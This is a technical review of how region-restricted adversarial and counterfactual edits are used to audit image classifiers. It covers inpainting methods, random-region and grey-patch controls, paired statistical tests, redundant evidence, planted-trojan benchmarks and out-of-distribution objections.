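Sobieski and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three pairs of ImageNet classes, changing pictures of each class into the other. For each pair, they used about 2,000 pictures from ImageNet's training set, all of which the network had classified correctly. The generator had learned from the same data, so it may have filled the region more realistically than it would in new photographs.

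Two papers report results on the same pairs, but their methods update the mask during the search. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the mask at every step from the classifier's gradient. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits a compressed version of the picture, updates the mask with Grad-CAM and pastes the original pixels back outside the final mask. DVCE, an older method, can change the whole picture.

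| Pair | Method | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, sorrel | DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| | Sobieski and colleagues | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| | Guo and colleagues | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| | Zeng and colleagues | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9% |
| Cheetah, cougar | DVCE | 46.9 | 54.1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 99.0% |
| | Sobieski and colleagues | 17.2 | 26.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 100% |
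| | Guo and colleagues | 37.4 | 46.3 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 100% |
| | Zeng and colleagues | 21.6 | 35.5 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Persian cat, Egyptian cat | DVCE | 46.6 | 59.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 98.5% |
| | Sobieski and colleagues | 23.0 | 40.0 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 100% |
| | Guo and colleagues | 36.2 | 50.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 100% |
| | Zeng and colleagues | 26.7 | 42.1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 100% |

In this table, Sobieski and colleagues' results are for masks covering 10% of the picture, which lowers their FID. When they enlarged the mask from 20% to 30% and kept the other settings the same, FID on the two cat breeds rose from 31.3 to 41.1, not far below DVCE's 46.6. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified areas can bias the measure.

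A low FID also does not show that an explanation is correct. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that ground-truth explanations are rarely available. These scores therefore compare the quality of the images rather than the accuracy of what they suggest about the model.

Guo and colleagues object that a fixed mask cannot follow an edit as it develops, for example when a new smile changes the shape of a face. In their smile test, replacing the fixed mask with a moving one lowered FID from 4.21 to 0.71. But experimenters cannot use a moving mask, or a moving patch, to test a region they have chosen. Zeng and colleagues note that leaving the pixels outside the final mask unchanged does not show that the region was well chosen.

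### What the restriction proves

Sobieski and colleagues say that their method allows causal inference about the model's reasoning. Part of this claim is certainly true. The changed pixels caused the change in the output, because the classifier is a fixed function and the two pictures differ only inside the mask. This is also true of a noise edit, but realistic content makes the change visible, so that a person can describe it.

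In one photograph of a cat, giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout was enough to change the label to "tiger". With the paws altered, the rest of the cat, including the snout, was not enough to keep the label "cat". But this does not show that the original label depended on the paws, because the label might have stayed "cat" if the paws had been covered.

Finding two separate edits is also a reason to keep looking after the first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends making several counterfactuals for each picture, each ideally changing a single concept, so that together they show all the relevant features.

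Another photograph showed two cucumbers. Turning one into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini", although the other cucumber was still there. The change shows that the zucchini influenced the label more than the remaining cucumber did, but not how much the model had relied on the replaced cucumber in the original.

Sobieski and colleagues also ran a test that shows that a flip reveals little about a region's importance. They paired the photographs at random with masks that resembled freehand brush strokes and had no connection to the classifier. The table compares the resulting flip rates with those for regions chosen by attribution.

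| Region | Share of the picture | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Persian cat, Egyptian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution, stronger guidance | 10% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen by attribution | 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Unrelated brush strokes | 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Chosen by attribution | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated brush strokes | 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

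The smaller brush strokes are best compared with the 20% attribution regions, which had the same guidance settings. The flip rates differ by 9.8, 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points, and the brush strokes' smaller area may explain part of this. On zebras and sorrels, a flip is only 1.1 times as likely in an attribution region as in an unrelated one, so it is very weak evidence that the region was important. A failure to flip is stronger evidence that the region was unimportant, because it is almost five times as likely in an unrelated region (12.4% against 2.6%).

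The unrelated masks often cover part of the animal by chance, so these results do not show that editing the background alone could change the label. Testing that would require masks of the same size that avoid the animal.

Realism does not show which regions are important either. Edits within the smaller brush strokes had FID scores of 6.7, 9.0 and 12.4, where lower is more realistic, compared with 9.5, 23.4 and 31.3 for the 20% attribution regions. Sobieski and colleagues explain that their method may leave much of an unrelated region unchanged, so the picture looks more realistic. COUT was higher for the brush strokes on zebras and sorrels but lower on the other two pairs.

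One comparison on pictures of zebras and sorrels used eleven attribution methods, each choosing 20% of the picture. Regions chosen by occlusion flipped 86.0% of the pictures and those chosen by Grad-CAM flipped 87.1%, so neither method did better than the unrelated brush strokes. The plain gradient had the highest flip rate, at 98.4%. The search uses the classifier's gradient to steer the filling, so it probably has the most influence where that gradient is large. If so, the flip rate for realistic content still mainly measures local sensitivity, as it does for noise.

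### How the generator shapes the answer

A counterfactual image depends on both the classifier and the generator, and a viewer sees only their combined result. Suppose a classifier distinguishes tigers from cats by stripes alone. A generator that has seen only orange tigers will probably add orange fur along with the stripes, and the viewer may conclude that the colour mattered too. Recolouring the new striped fur grey would test whether it did.

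Sobieski and colleagues adapted their guidance to three other inpainting methods, again with automatically chosen regions. All three flipped the classifier's decision on at least 96% of the pictures for every pair. On the two cat breeds, the S³ similarity to the original was 0.38 with RePaint, 0.62 with MCG and 0.63 with DDRM, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for their own method. The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences come from the generators and their settings.

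The generator's training data also matter. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on about 5 billion images, while an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million. The generator may therefore add features that were absent from the classifier's training data. Sobieski and colleagues argue that nobody should expect the classifier to handle such features correctly, so they chose a generator trained on the same data as the classifier.

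Zeng and colleagues measured how often the two networks pull in different directions. At each step, they compared the classifier's push u with the generator's direction v. When the two partly oppose each other, the opposing part of the push is

(u·v / ‖v‖²) v.

These conflicts were frequent, and towards the end of the process they became more common but usually weaker. In a test on smiles, keeping the whole opposing part raised FID from 2.18 to 4.47, while removing it entirely lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. The method keeps less of the opposing part when the conflict is more severe, and it retained 83% to 89% across five tasks. The experimenter's choice of setting therefore partly determines how closely the final picture follows the classifier.

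Edits made with a generator can still contain adversarial noise. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (*Looking in the Mirror*, 2025) trained a generator to draw pictures from the classifier's own internal features. When they penalised the pixel distance from the original, the generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the label. They replaced this penalty with one that makes distances between pictures match distances between their features. Luu, Le and colleagues (*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, 2025) instead prune the adversarial part of the classifier's gradient and use an attribution map to choose the region.

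*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) checks for such noise by counting how many of the edits that flip the classifier's decision also flip a retrained classifier's decision. Patterns that exploit the exact weights of one network should not flip the retrained classifier, but noise that transfers between networks could, and many of Ozbulak and colleagues' confined edits did transfer.

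A realistic filling can also change more than it needs to. *FiRe* (2026) found that when the target was a smile, a mask around the mouth did not prevent excessive changes inside the mask. To limit these changes, its method adjusts the guidance strength and stops early. A large edit changes many features at once, so a viewer cannot tell which were needed.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the classifier into the generator, so that users can switch named concepts on and off. This removes the need for a separate classifier that works on noisy images, but makes the method less suitable for testing an existing classifier.

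*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* edits a scan using pixel values from another scan instead of a generator. To alter a brain scan that the classifier labels "no tumour", the method finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and the small set of pixels in it that is sufficient for that label. It then moves the pixels under a mask step by step towards values from that set until the label changes. If one mask fails, it tries a larger one. A clinician can choose where the mask goes to test a particular part of the brain.

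The researchers argue that an audit does not need realistic pictures, because it should find errors such as a classifier reporting a tumour when given a patch that looks nothing like one. This is a good argument for using unrealistic patches to test how a classifier can fail. But they are less useful for learning which visible signs of a tumour the classifier normally uses, and the choice of reference scan still affects the result.

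### Swapping in parts of real photographs

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, take the new content from real photographs of the target class. They divide the classifier's internal features into a 7 by 7 grid and replace cells from the original picture with cells from those photographs. One source photograph gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible replacements. The method makes the replacement with the best score and repeats the process until the label changes.

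Real content can still produce a meaningless explanation. An earlier version of the method, which considered only the target's probability, sometimes replaced a bird's wing with another bird's head. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore maximise

log g + λ log L,

where g is the probability of the target class, L estimates how likely the two cells are to show the same body part, and λ is 0.4. A separate network, which learned without labels, supplies the features for L. The method also draws on several photographs of the target class, because a single one may not show the relevant part clearly.

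On a dataset of 200 bird species, these changes raised the share of replacements that matched the same body part from 8.3% to 35.3%. The average number of replacements needed to change the label fell from 5.5 to 3.9 because of the additional photographs. With only one photograph, the body-part term raised the number to 6.8 because it ruled out some of the most effective replacements.

The researchers also tested the explanations on people, who studied pairs of highlighted regions from two unfamiliar species and then classified new pictures. Participants were right 80.5% of the time with the new method and 76.7% with the earlier version. This shows that the highlighted regions help people distinguish the species, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on them.

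To test a chosen region, an experimenter could allow replacements only in its cells, but the boundary would be much less exact than that of a pixel mask. In VGG-16, one of the two networks in the study, each cell has a receptive field 212 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture. A replaced cell can therefore carry information from almost anywhere in the other photograph, and the mixture of features may not correspond to any real picture. Pasting pixels instead would keep the change inside the mask but create visible seams that could affect the classifier.

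### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues use neither a mask nor a generator. They search for an edited picture x′ that minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the margin of the original class, and T is a target below zero, so the first term pushes the picture across the decision boundary. The middle term is a perceptual penalty. It discourages edits that change C_l, the activity in layer l of the network, much more than a small change to the picture should. The last term keeps the pixel changes small.

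The resulting edits tend to fall on the main object, not the background. In one example, they highlighted a butterfly rather than the flowers around it. To measure this, the researchers drew a box around the largest changed area and counted how often it failed to match the box around the object. The failure rate was 46% for ordinary adversarial edits and 43% with the penalty, each at its best threshold. In a test that picks one point per object, the penalty raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%.

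These gains are modest, partly because ordinary adversarial edits were already somewhat concentrated on objects once the researchers blurred the map of changes. They also used half of the pictures in the box test to choose which layers to penalise, which may have made the penalty look slightly more effective.

People cannot see the edits, so the edits show where the network is sensitive but not which visible feature matters. In some pictures they also highlighted things other than the object, such as children near a tricycle or people in front of a mountain. The box test counts these highlights as errors, but they may be accurate if the classifier uses children as evidence for a tricycle. An edit that stays on the object also scores well even if the classifier relies on the background.

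## Checking what a result supports

An edit confined to one region may flip a decision because the mask is large, because it covers part of the picture, or because the network is vulnerable to edits in any region. An edit may fail because the search stopped too soon or because another region carries the same evidence. An experimenter can separate these explanations by editing random regions of equal area, placing ordinary content in the same region, running a stronger search, and repeating the test on a second model and on an adversarially trained model.

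### Random regions of equal area

The experimenter repeats the search in randomly placed regions of the same size and shape, with the same number of iterations and restarts. If the flip rates are similar, edits almost anywhere would have caused the flips, so they can't be credited to the chosen region in particular. This happened when edits inside unrelated brush strokes flipped nearly as many pictures as edits in regions chosen by attribution.

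In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), covering the areas that people had marked as evidence for a photograph's composition lowered a classifier's score much more than covering random areas of the same size. Covering the whole picture could lower the score even further, so a comparison of masks of different sizes would favour the largest one.

Some controls can be harder to beat than random positions. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested 15 attribution methods on a detector of AI-generated photographs. They compared the methods with three maps made without using the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and the picture's edges. A method passed only if it beat the best of these by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. In fully generated photographs, removing the centre changed the detector's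 score less than removing random areas did, so a centre control alone would have been too easy to beat.

### Ordinary content in the same place

Covering the chosen region with an unoptimised patch shows how many of the model's decisions flip because the original content is hidden. This patch can be plain grey, a shuffled copy of the optimised patch, or a piece cut from another photograph.

If a patch works by covering part of the picture, a plain patch changes the model's decision on almost as many pictures as an optimised one. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020), a patch of random pixels lowered the average confidence of the object detector YOLO from 0.904 to 0.901. An optimised patch of the same size lowered it by 0.692, so nearly all of the effect came from the pattern.

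A natural patch used as a control should come from a picture that contains neither the target class nor anything similar to it, because natural patches can also make a network report that class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) searched a large collection of pictures for patches that would make a network report a chosen class. About 6.9% of the patches they selected worked on at least half of the photographs. The success rate was 10.4% for patches cut from the centre of pictures of the target class.

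The grey patch also helps check the search method. If filling the region with grey changes the model's decision on a picture, but a search that can put any pixel values in that region finds no change that does so, the search has missed an edit that exists.

### A worked audit

Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 100 photographs of dogs on lawns and selects a patch of grass in each. Optimised edits to the grass change the model's decision on 80 photographs. The same kind of edit to a random region of equal area changes it on 72, and covering the grass with a grey patch changes it on 15. Editing the grass instead of a random region therefore raises the rate of changed decisions by 8 percentage points.

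If the two flip rates came from separate samples of 100 pictures, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100) ≈ 0.060.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, each way. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 20 points, so the audit would not have shown that the grass is easier to exploit.

But both searches used the same pictures, and some pictures are easy to flip wherever the edit goes. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the pictures on which the two searches disagree. Let b be the number that flip only through the grass, and c the number that flip only through the random region. The difference b − c is always 8, but the half-width of its 95% interval is about

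1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

where n is the number of pictures. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, asks how often chance would produce such an uneven split if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. All three rows below fit the audit's totals.

| Flip only through the grass | Flip only through the random region | 95% interval for the difference | Probability under chance |
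|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 ± 5 points | 0.008 |
| 18 | 10 | 8 ± 10 points | 0.19 |
| 28 | 20 | 8 ± 13 points | 0.31 |

The same totals can therefore be strong evidence or hardly any, and readers can't tell which if a study publishes only "80% against 72%". If disagreements were as frequent as in the middle row, an experimenter would need about 340 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

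Testing several random regions per picture gives a steadier baseline, but regions from the same picture are not independent samples. For each picture, the experimenter can score the grass edit as 1 if it flips the decision and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the share of random regions that flip it, and then average these differences across pictures. To find the interval for that average, the experimenter can resample the pictures many times, keeping each picture's regions together. Related pictures should stay together too. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of 217 scenes, and resampling scenes instead of photographs widened their intervals by 5% to 64%.

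Even if the 8-point difference were convincing, it would be small, because edits to the grass would flip the model's decision only 1.1 times as often as edits to a random region. Edits to random regions flip 72 of the 100 pictures, so no chosen region could score more than 28 points higher. Comparing the smallest edit found to flip the decision in each region, picture by picture, would be more informative.

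The grey patch shows that at least 65 of the 80 flips needed optimised content. To learn whether the grass supported the original labels, the experimenter should also place grey patches over the random regions. If those patches flip only 3 pictures, the original content of the grass probably matters more than that of an average region. This comparison is better evidence of the model's reliance on the grass than the 80 adversarial flips are.

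### A stronger search

A flip rate that keeps rising with more iterations or restarts is a sign that the search stopped too early. Suppose that in the audit, ten times as many iterations raised the flips from 80 to 85 for the grass and from 72 to 84 for the random regions. The difference would shrink from 8 flips to 1, so most of it would have come from the search. This check is worth making even when a short search appears to have settled, because the results of Rao and colleagues included a false plateau.

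The patch's starting content also affects how well an attack works. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes attacks on a network that estimates a person's position for a small drone. Patches that started as a human figure worked better than those that started as white or random pixels. Restarting only from random noise may therefore miss some of the strongest edits.

If the first optimiser uses gradients, the second should use a different method, such as random search. If random search flips pictures that the gradient search could not, the gradient was a poor guide for those pictures. The experimenter can then count a picture as flipped if either search succeeds, and apply the same rule to every region.

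### A second model and an adversarially trained model

Testing a second model can help show whether a result reflects the pictures or a quirk of one network. The experimenter can retrain the same architecture from a different random initialization, then try a different architecture. If the ranking of regions changes with the initialization alone, it is weak evidence about the pictures.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of agreement in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They used an image generator to vary visible features of skin lesions, such as pigmentation, and recorded how much each feature changed a classifier's score. Between networks that differed only in their random start, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.32 for TCAV, a method that measures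 sensitivity to directions in a network's internal activity. However, agreement does not show that a method is correct. A simple regression on ordinary photographs reached 0.98, although it measures association and cannot separate features that usually occur together.

How well an attribution method performs can also depend on the model. On one of Kuturin and colleagues' detectors, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no attribution method beat random maps, but on another detector 12 of the 15 methods did.

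Adversarial training adds correctly labelled edited pictures to the training set, which makes a network harder to flip with faint or meaningless patterns. Testing such a network helps to distinguish a general weakness of ordinary networks from something specific to the region. If the flip rates of 80% and 72% fell to 12% and 10%, the original edits were probably exploiting patterns that have little to do with grass. If the rates fell to 45% and 10%, the grass would be more likely to contain features that both networks use.

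The type of adversarial training affects this comparison. Rao and colleagues expected training on patches in one fixed position to protect poorly against patches elsewhere. In a network trained that way, the protected corner could look unimportant. Adversarial training can also change which features a network uses, so the result supports a conclusion about the original network but cannot prove it.

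### When two regions carry the same evidence

All five checks can still miss a region that matters. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is max(a, b) − 0.5, where a measures evidence from the head and b measures evidence from the body. The label is "dog" when the score is above zero, and for one photograph a = b = 1.

| Regions suppressed | a | b | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Dog |
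| Head | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Dog |
| Body | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Dog |
| Head and body | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Not dog |

Testing one region at a time suggests that neither the head nor the body matters, since suppressing either one leaves the score unchanged. An adversarial search has the same problem if edits to the head can change only a and edits to the body can change only b, because no edit confined to one region can then bring the score to zero. A search that can edit both regions only has to lower a and b to 0.5 each, a change with an L2 length of about 0.71.

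Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for experiments on the internal parts of neural networks. In his example, taken from philosophy, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one changes nothing, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller notes that effects in networks often add up instead, and then each cause's share can still be measured. If the score were 0.6a + 0.6b − 0.5, suppressing the head would lower it from 0.7 to 0.1 without changing the label. Recording the margin would reveal the head's effect in this case, but not in the one in the table.

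Image classifiers do show this kind of redundancy. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the network to predict the class, but removing that patch did not lower its confidence. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025), a search found five separate explanations for one photograph of a boat, some covering parts of the boat and others covering the water and the sky.

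In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures into 49 squares. They then searched for minimal groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was blurred or black. About 80% of the pictures had such a group of at most ten squares, roughly a fifth of the picture.

The reported figures for how many groups with no squares in common each picture has conflict. One table gives an average of 1.87, while another gives one group for 79% of pictures and two for 15%, which implies an average closer to 1.2. Even by the lower count, about 18% of pictures had at least two separate regions that were each enough for the model to predict the class.

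Finding redundant regions by suppressing them requires joint masks, which cover several regions at once. With 49 squares, there are 1,176 pairs, about 1.9 million groups of five, and roughly 560 trillion (2⁴⁹) combinations in all. At ten seconds per search, testing every pair in one picture would take over three hours, and testing every group of five would take about seven months.

Shitole and colleagues reduced the work with two searches guided by an attribution map. One tried only combinations of the ten squares with the highest attribution. The other kept the most promising groups of squares and added one square at a time. Both can miss a region that the map ranks low.

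Under the nesting rule, if no adversarial edit to the head and body together can flip the label, no edit to either alone can. The experimenter can therefore start with a large mask and divide it only if the search finds an edit that flips the label. The rule does not hold for occlusion, as Kelly and Chockler found with their ladybug.

Keeping one region and hiding the rest avoids the need for joint masks. In the example, the head alone and the body alone each give a score of 0.5, so this test finds both. Mueller similarly recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. For images, adding a cause could mean pasting the dog's head into a photograph without a dog.

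### Tests with a known answer

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows which region a network relies on, because the network may have learned a cue that no person would think of. This makes these checks harder to trust, so researchers plant a cue during training and test whether a method can find it.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) takes the simplest approach, using pictures of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so a correct attribution map should highlight only the shape.

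Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared. Four triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, and four were natural objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada". Poisoning one training picture in 3,000 was enough to plant the patch trojans, which worked on 92% to 98% of test pictures.

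The researchers then gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained the patches and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. They also tested nine methods that create images of the suspected trigger from scratch. People looked at these images and then chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped them answer correctly more than half the time.

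*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a later contest. Entrants had to identify four secret natural triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which an auditor of a real system may not have. Triggers based on visual style remained hard to find.

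Attribution can also help detect trojaned networks without knowing the trigger, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). It works less well for object detection and segmentation, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the attribution map. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, instead trace a prediction to regions of specific training images. They report that this exposes patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution misses.

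Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted trojan may be much easier to find than a natural flaw, because it is usually a strong, simple association. Planting cues of different strengths makes the test more informative. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, using a different colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier at each level. The classifiers trained on a larger share of pictures with the block relied more on it and less on the real content.

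An experimenter could use the same design to test region-restricted edits, by measuring the gap in flip rate between edits at the block's position and edits in random regions of equal area. A high flip rate at the block is not enough, because edits there would also flip many decisions of a classifier trained without the cue. The gap should be near zero for that classifier and grow as the cue becomes more common in the training data.

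The assumed answer in a known-answer test can be wrong, as Rahman and colleagues found. They trained a control classifier to detect a blue-whitish veil, one of the signs of melanoma, by having it distinguish the pictures with the highest veil scores from those with the lowest. But hardly any picture had a clear veil, and the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The audit failed to identify the veil as the target, probably because the classifier had learned to detect other features.

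The researchers then matched pictures so that each pair differed in the target feature but barely in the others. The audit identified the target in all 16 controls, while TCAV identified it in 11. Labels from a second evaluator gave the same result for three of the four features, but the fourth had too few matched pairs to test.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, which taught them nothing real about melanoma. These classifiers still showed statistically significant responses to some features. To adjust for differences in scale, the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the normal spread of its scores. After this adjustment, the real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the shuffled-label ones. One shuffled-label classifier's largest effect had looked negligible before the adjustment, at 2% of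 the typical value for the real classifiers, but rose to 47% after it. A region audit that compares margins between networks needs the same correction.

### Edited images outside the training distribution

A common objection to these tests is that a photograph with a grey square or optimised noise resembles nothing in the training data, so the network's output may reflect how it handles strange pictures rather than how it classifies ordinary ones.

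In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), He, Chen and colleagues measured how often edits to CIFAR-10 pictures make them unlike the training data. They took the 10% of features that each explanation method ranked highest and either deleted them, added them to another picture or placed them on a black background. A separate detector classed 10% of the original test pictures as outside the training distribution, compared with 64% after deletion, 59% after the features were added to another picture and almost 100% on a black background.

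For most methods, deleting random features also lowered the network's score more than deleting the features the method ranked highest. He and colleagues call this random dominance. Since a random selection cannot be a good explanation, they conclude that the deletion test was measuring something other than the quality of explanations, probably the network's reaction to unnatural images.

Their alternative, trend-based testing, checks whether an explanation changes in step with a known change. They use three versions:

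- A trigger is trained into the network gradually. As the network learns it, the explanation should cover more of the trigger.
- A trojaned network receives pictures with between 10% and 100% of the trigger. The explanation should again follow the rise in the target class's probability.
- An ordinary network is saved at intervals during training. The explanation should change most when the training loss changes most.

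The score is the correlation between the two trends. On CIFAR-10, occlusion and a smoothed form of integrated gradients each averaged 0.71 over the three tests. But the tests can disagree. In the paper's examples, the plain gradient scored 0.98 in the gradual-training test and −0.88 in the partial-trigger test. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the response, so a map whose coverage of the trigger rises from 1% to 2% could score as well as one whose coverage rises from 10% to 90%. The partial-trigger test may not fully avoid the objection either, since fragments of a trigger can also be unfamiliar to the network.

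The objection is weaker against a claim about worst-case sensitivity. A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, including strange ones, and an attacker can submit those images. If an edit of length 0.3 inside the grass flips the label, the model is sensitive to that edit, even if the edited picture looks unnatural. However, this shows only that the region can change the decision. The objection still applies to claims about what the model uses in ordinary photographs, and the experimenter needs realistic replacements to test those.

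Every way of filling in a masked region has problems. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that some common fills push pictures much further from the training distribution than others, while some remove too little information. An image generator can rebuild what the mask was supposed to remove. In one example, two very different masks led to nearly the same reconstructed picture and therefore the same score. Kuturin and colleagues found that filling areas with their average colour instead of a blur reversed the apparent advantage of a family of methods on one detector. Results that hold for several fills are therefore more convincing than results for one.

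### Whether attribution can find the edited region

If attribution reliably located an adversarial edit, an experimenter could use it to check which pixels changed the prediction. Recent defences suggest that attribution can at least help undo the edit. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, or concepts, and estimates how much each affects the prediction. For each of the two concepts with the largest estimated effects, it blurs the 5% of pixels that most strongly activate that concept.

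They tested this on a ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, using only pictures that a patch had caused the model to misclassify. Blurring restored the correct prediction for 94% of pictures with patches covering 1% of the area, and for 96% with patches covering 2% or 3%. When they blurred only the top 1% of pixels for each concept, the rates fell to between 52% and 62%.

A defence can restore a prediction without finding the patch exactly. Some adversarial patterns stop working when they move by a single pixel, so blurring part of a patch could be enough. Mehrotra and colleagues did not measure how much of the patch their method blurred, and they acknowledge that it may also blur pixels beside the patch. Blurring the same number of random pixels for comparison would show how much the choice of location helped. Mehrotra and colleagues also did not test patches designed to evade the defence.

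The same blur lowered the network's accuracy on pictures without adversarial edits only from 99.8% to 97.9%, even though it targeted pixels linked to the most influential concepts. Redundancy could explain the small drop, since the rest of the picture was usually enough for the network to assign the correct label.

More direct tests of location are less encouraging. Dutta and Zhang found that the peak of a Grad-CAM map usually lay outside the edited patch, and the gradient maps for the corner patches in *LaVAN* also often highlighted other parts of the image. In Kuturin and colleagues' test on photographs with ordinary AI edits, the strongest point of an occlusion map fell inside the edited area 60.5% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple edge map.

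Attribution maps also highlight content that the model legitimately uses. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), maps for a robot's camera images highlighted both the adversarial patch and the robot itself. The defence could tell the two apart only because the robot's position sensors showed where its body should appear. An ordinary photograph has no such sensor data, but an experimenter who made the edit already has the mask, which is a better record of the edited region than any current attribution map.

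### The strongest claim each result permits

| Result | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| An edit in the region flips the decision | Some content there, within the stated limit, changes this model's decision on this picture |
| A search finds no flip | This search found no successful edit within the limit |
| A verifier proves that no flip exists | No edit to the region within the limit can change the decision |
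| The region flips about as often as random regions of equal area | The model is sensitive to edits of this size, with no evidence that the region is special |
| The region flips more often, and a paired interval excludes zero | Decisions on pictures like these are easier to flip through this region than through a random one of equal area |
| Optimised content flips many pictures and plain content few | Most of the flips depend on the optimised pattern, not on covering the region |
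| Plain content flips more pictures here than in random regions | Compared with that fill, the region's original content supports the label more often than that of a random region |
| A realistic replacement flips the decision | That visible change is enough to change the label of this picture |
| The ranking of regions repeats in independently trained models | The sensitivity probably comes from the pictures or the shared training data, not from one network |
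| The difference between regions persists in an adversarially trained model | The region probably contains features that the second model uses, and the original model may use them too |
| Suppressing the region leaves the label unchanged | The region is not necessary for the label under that replacement, although it may be sufficient |
| Keeping only the region preserves the label | The region is sufficient against that background |
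| Suppressing two regions flips the label, but suppressing either alone does not | Under that replacement, the label survives the loss of either region but not of both |
| A method finds a planted cue and gives no false alarm in a clean model | The method can detect cues of that kind and strength |
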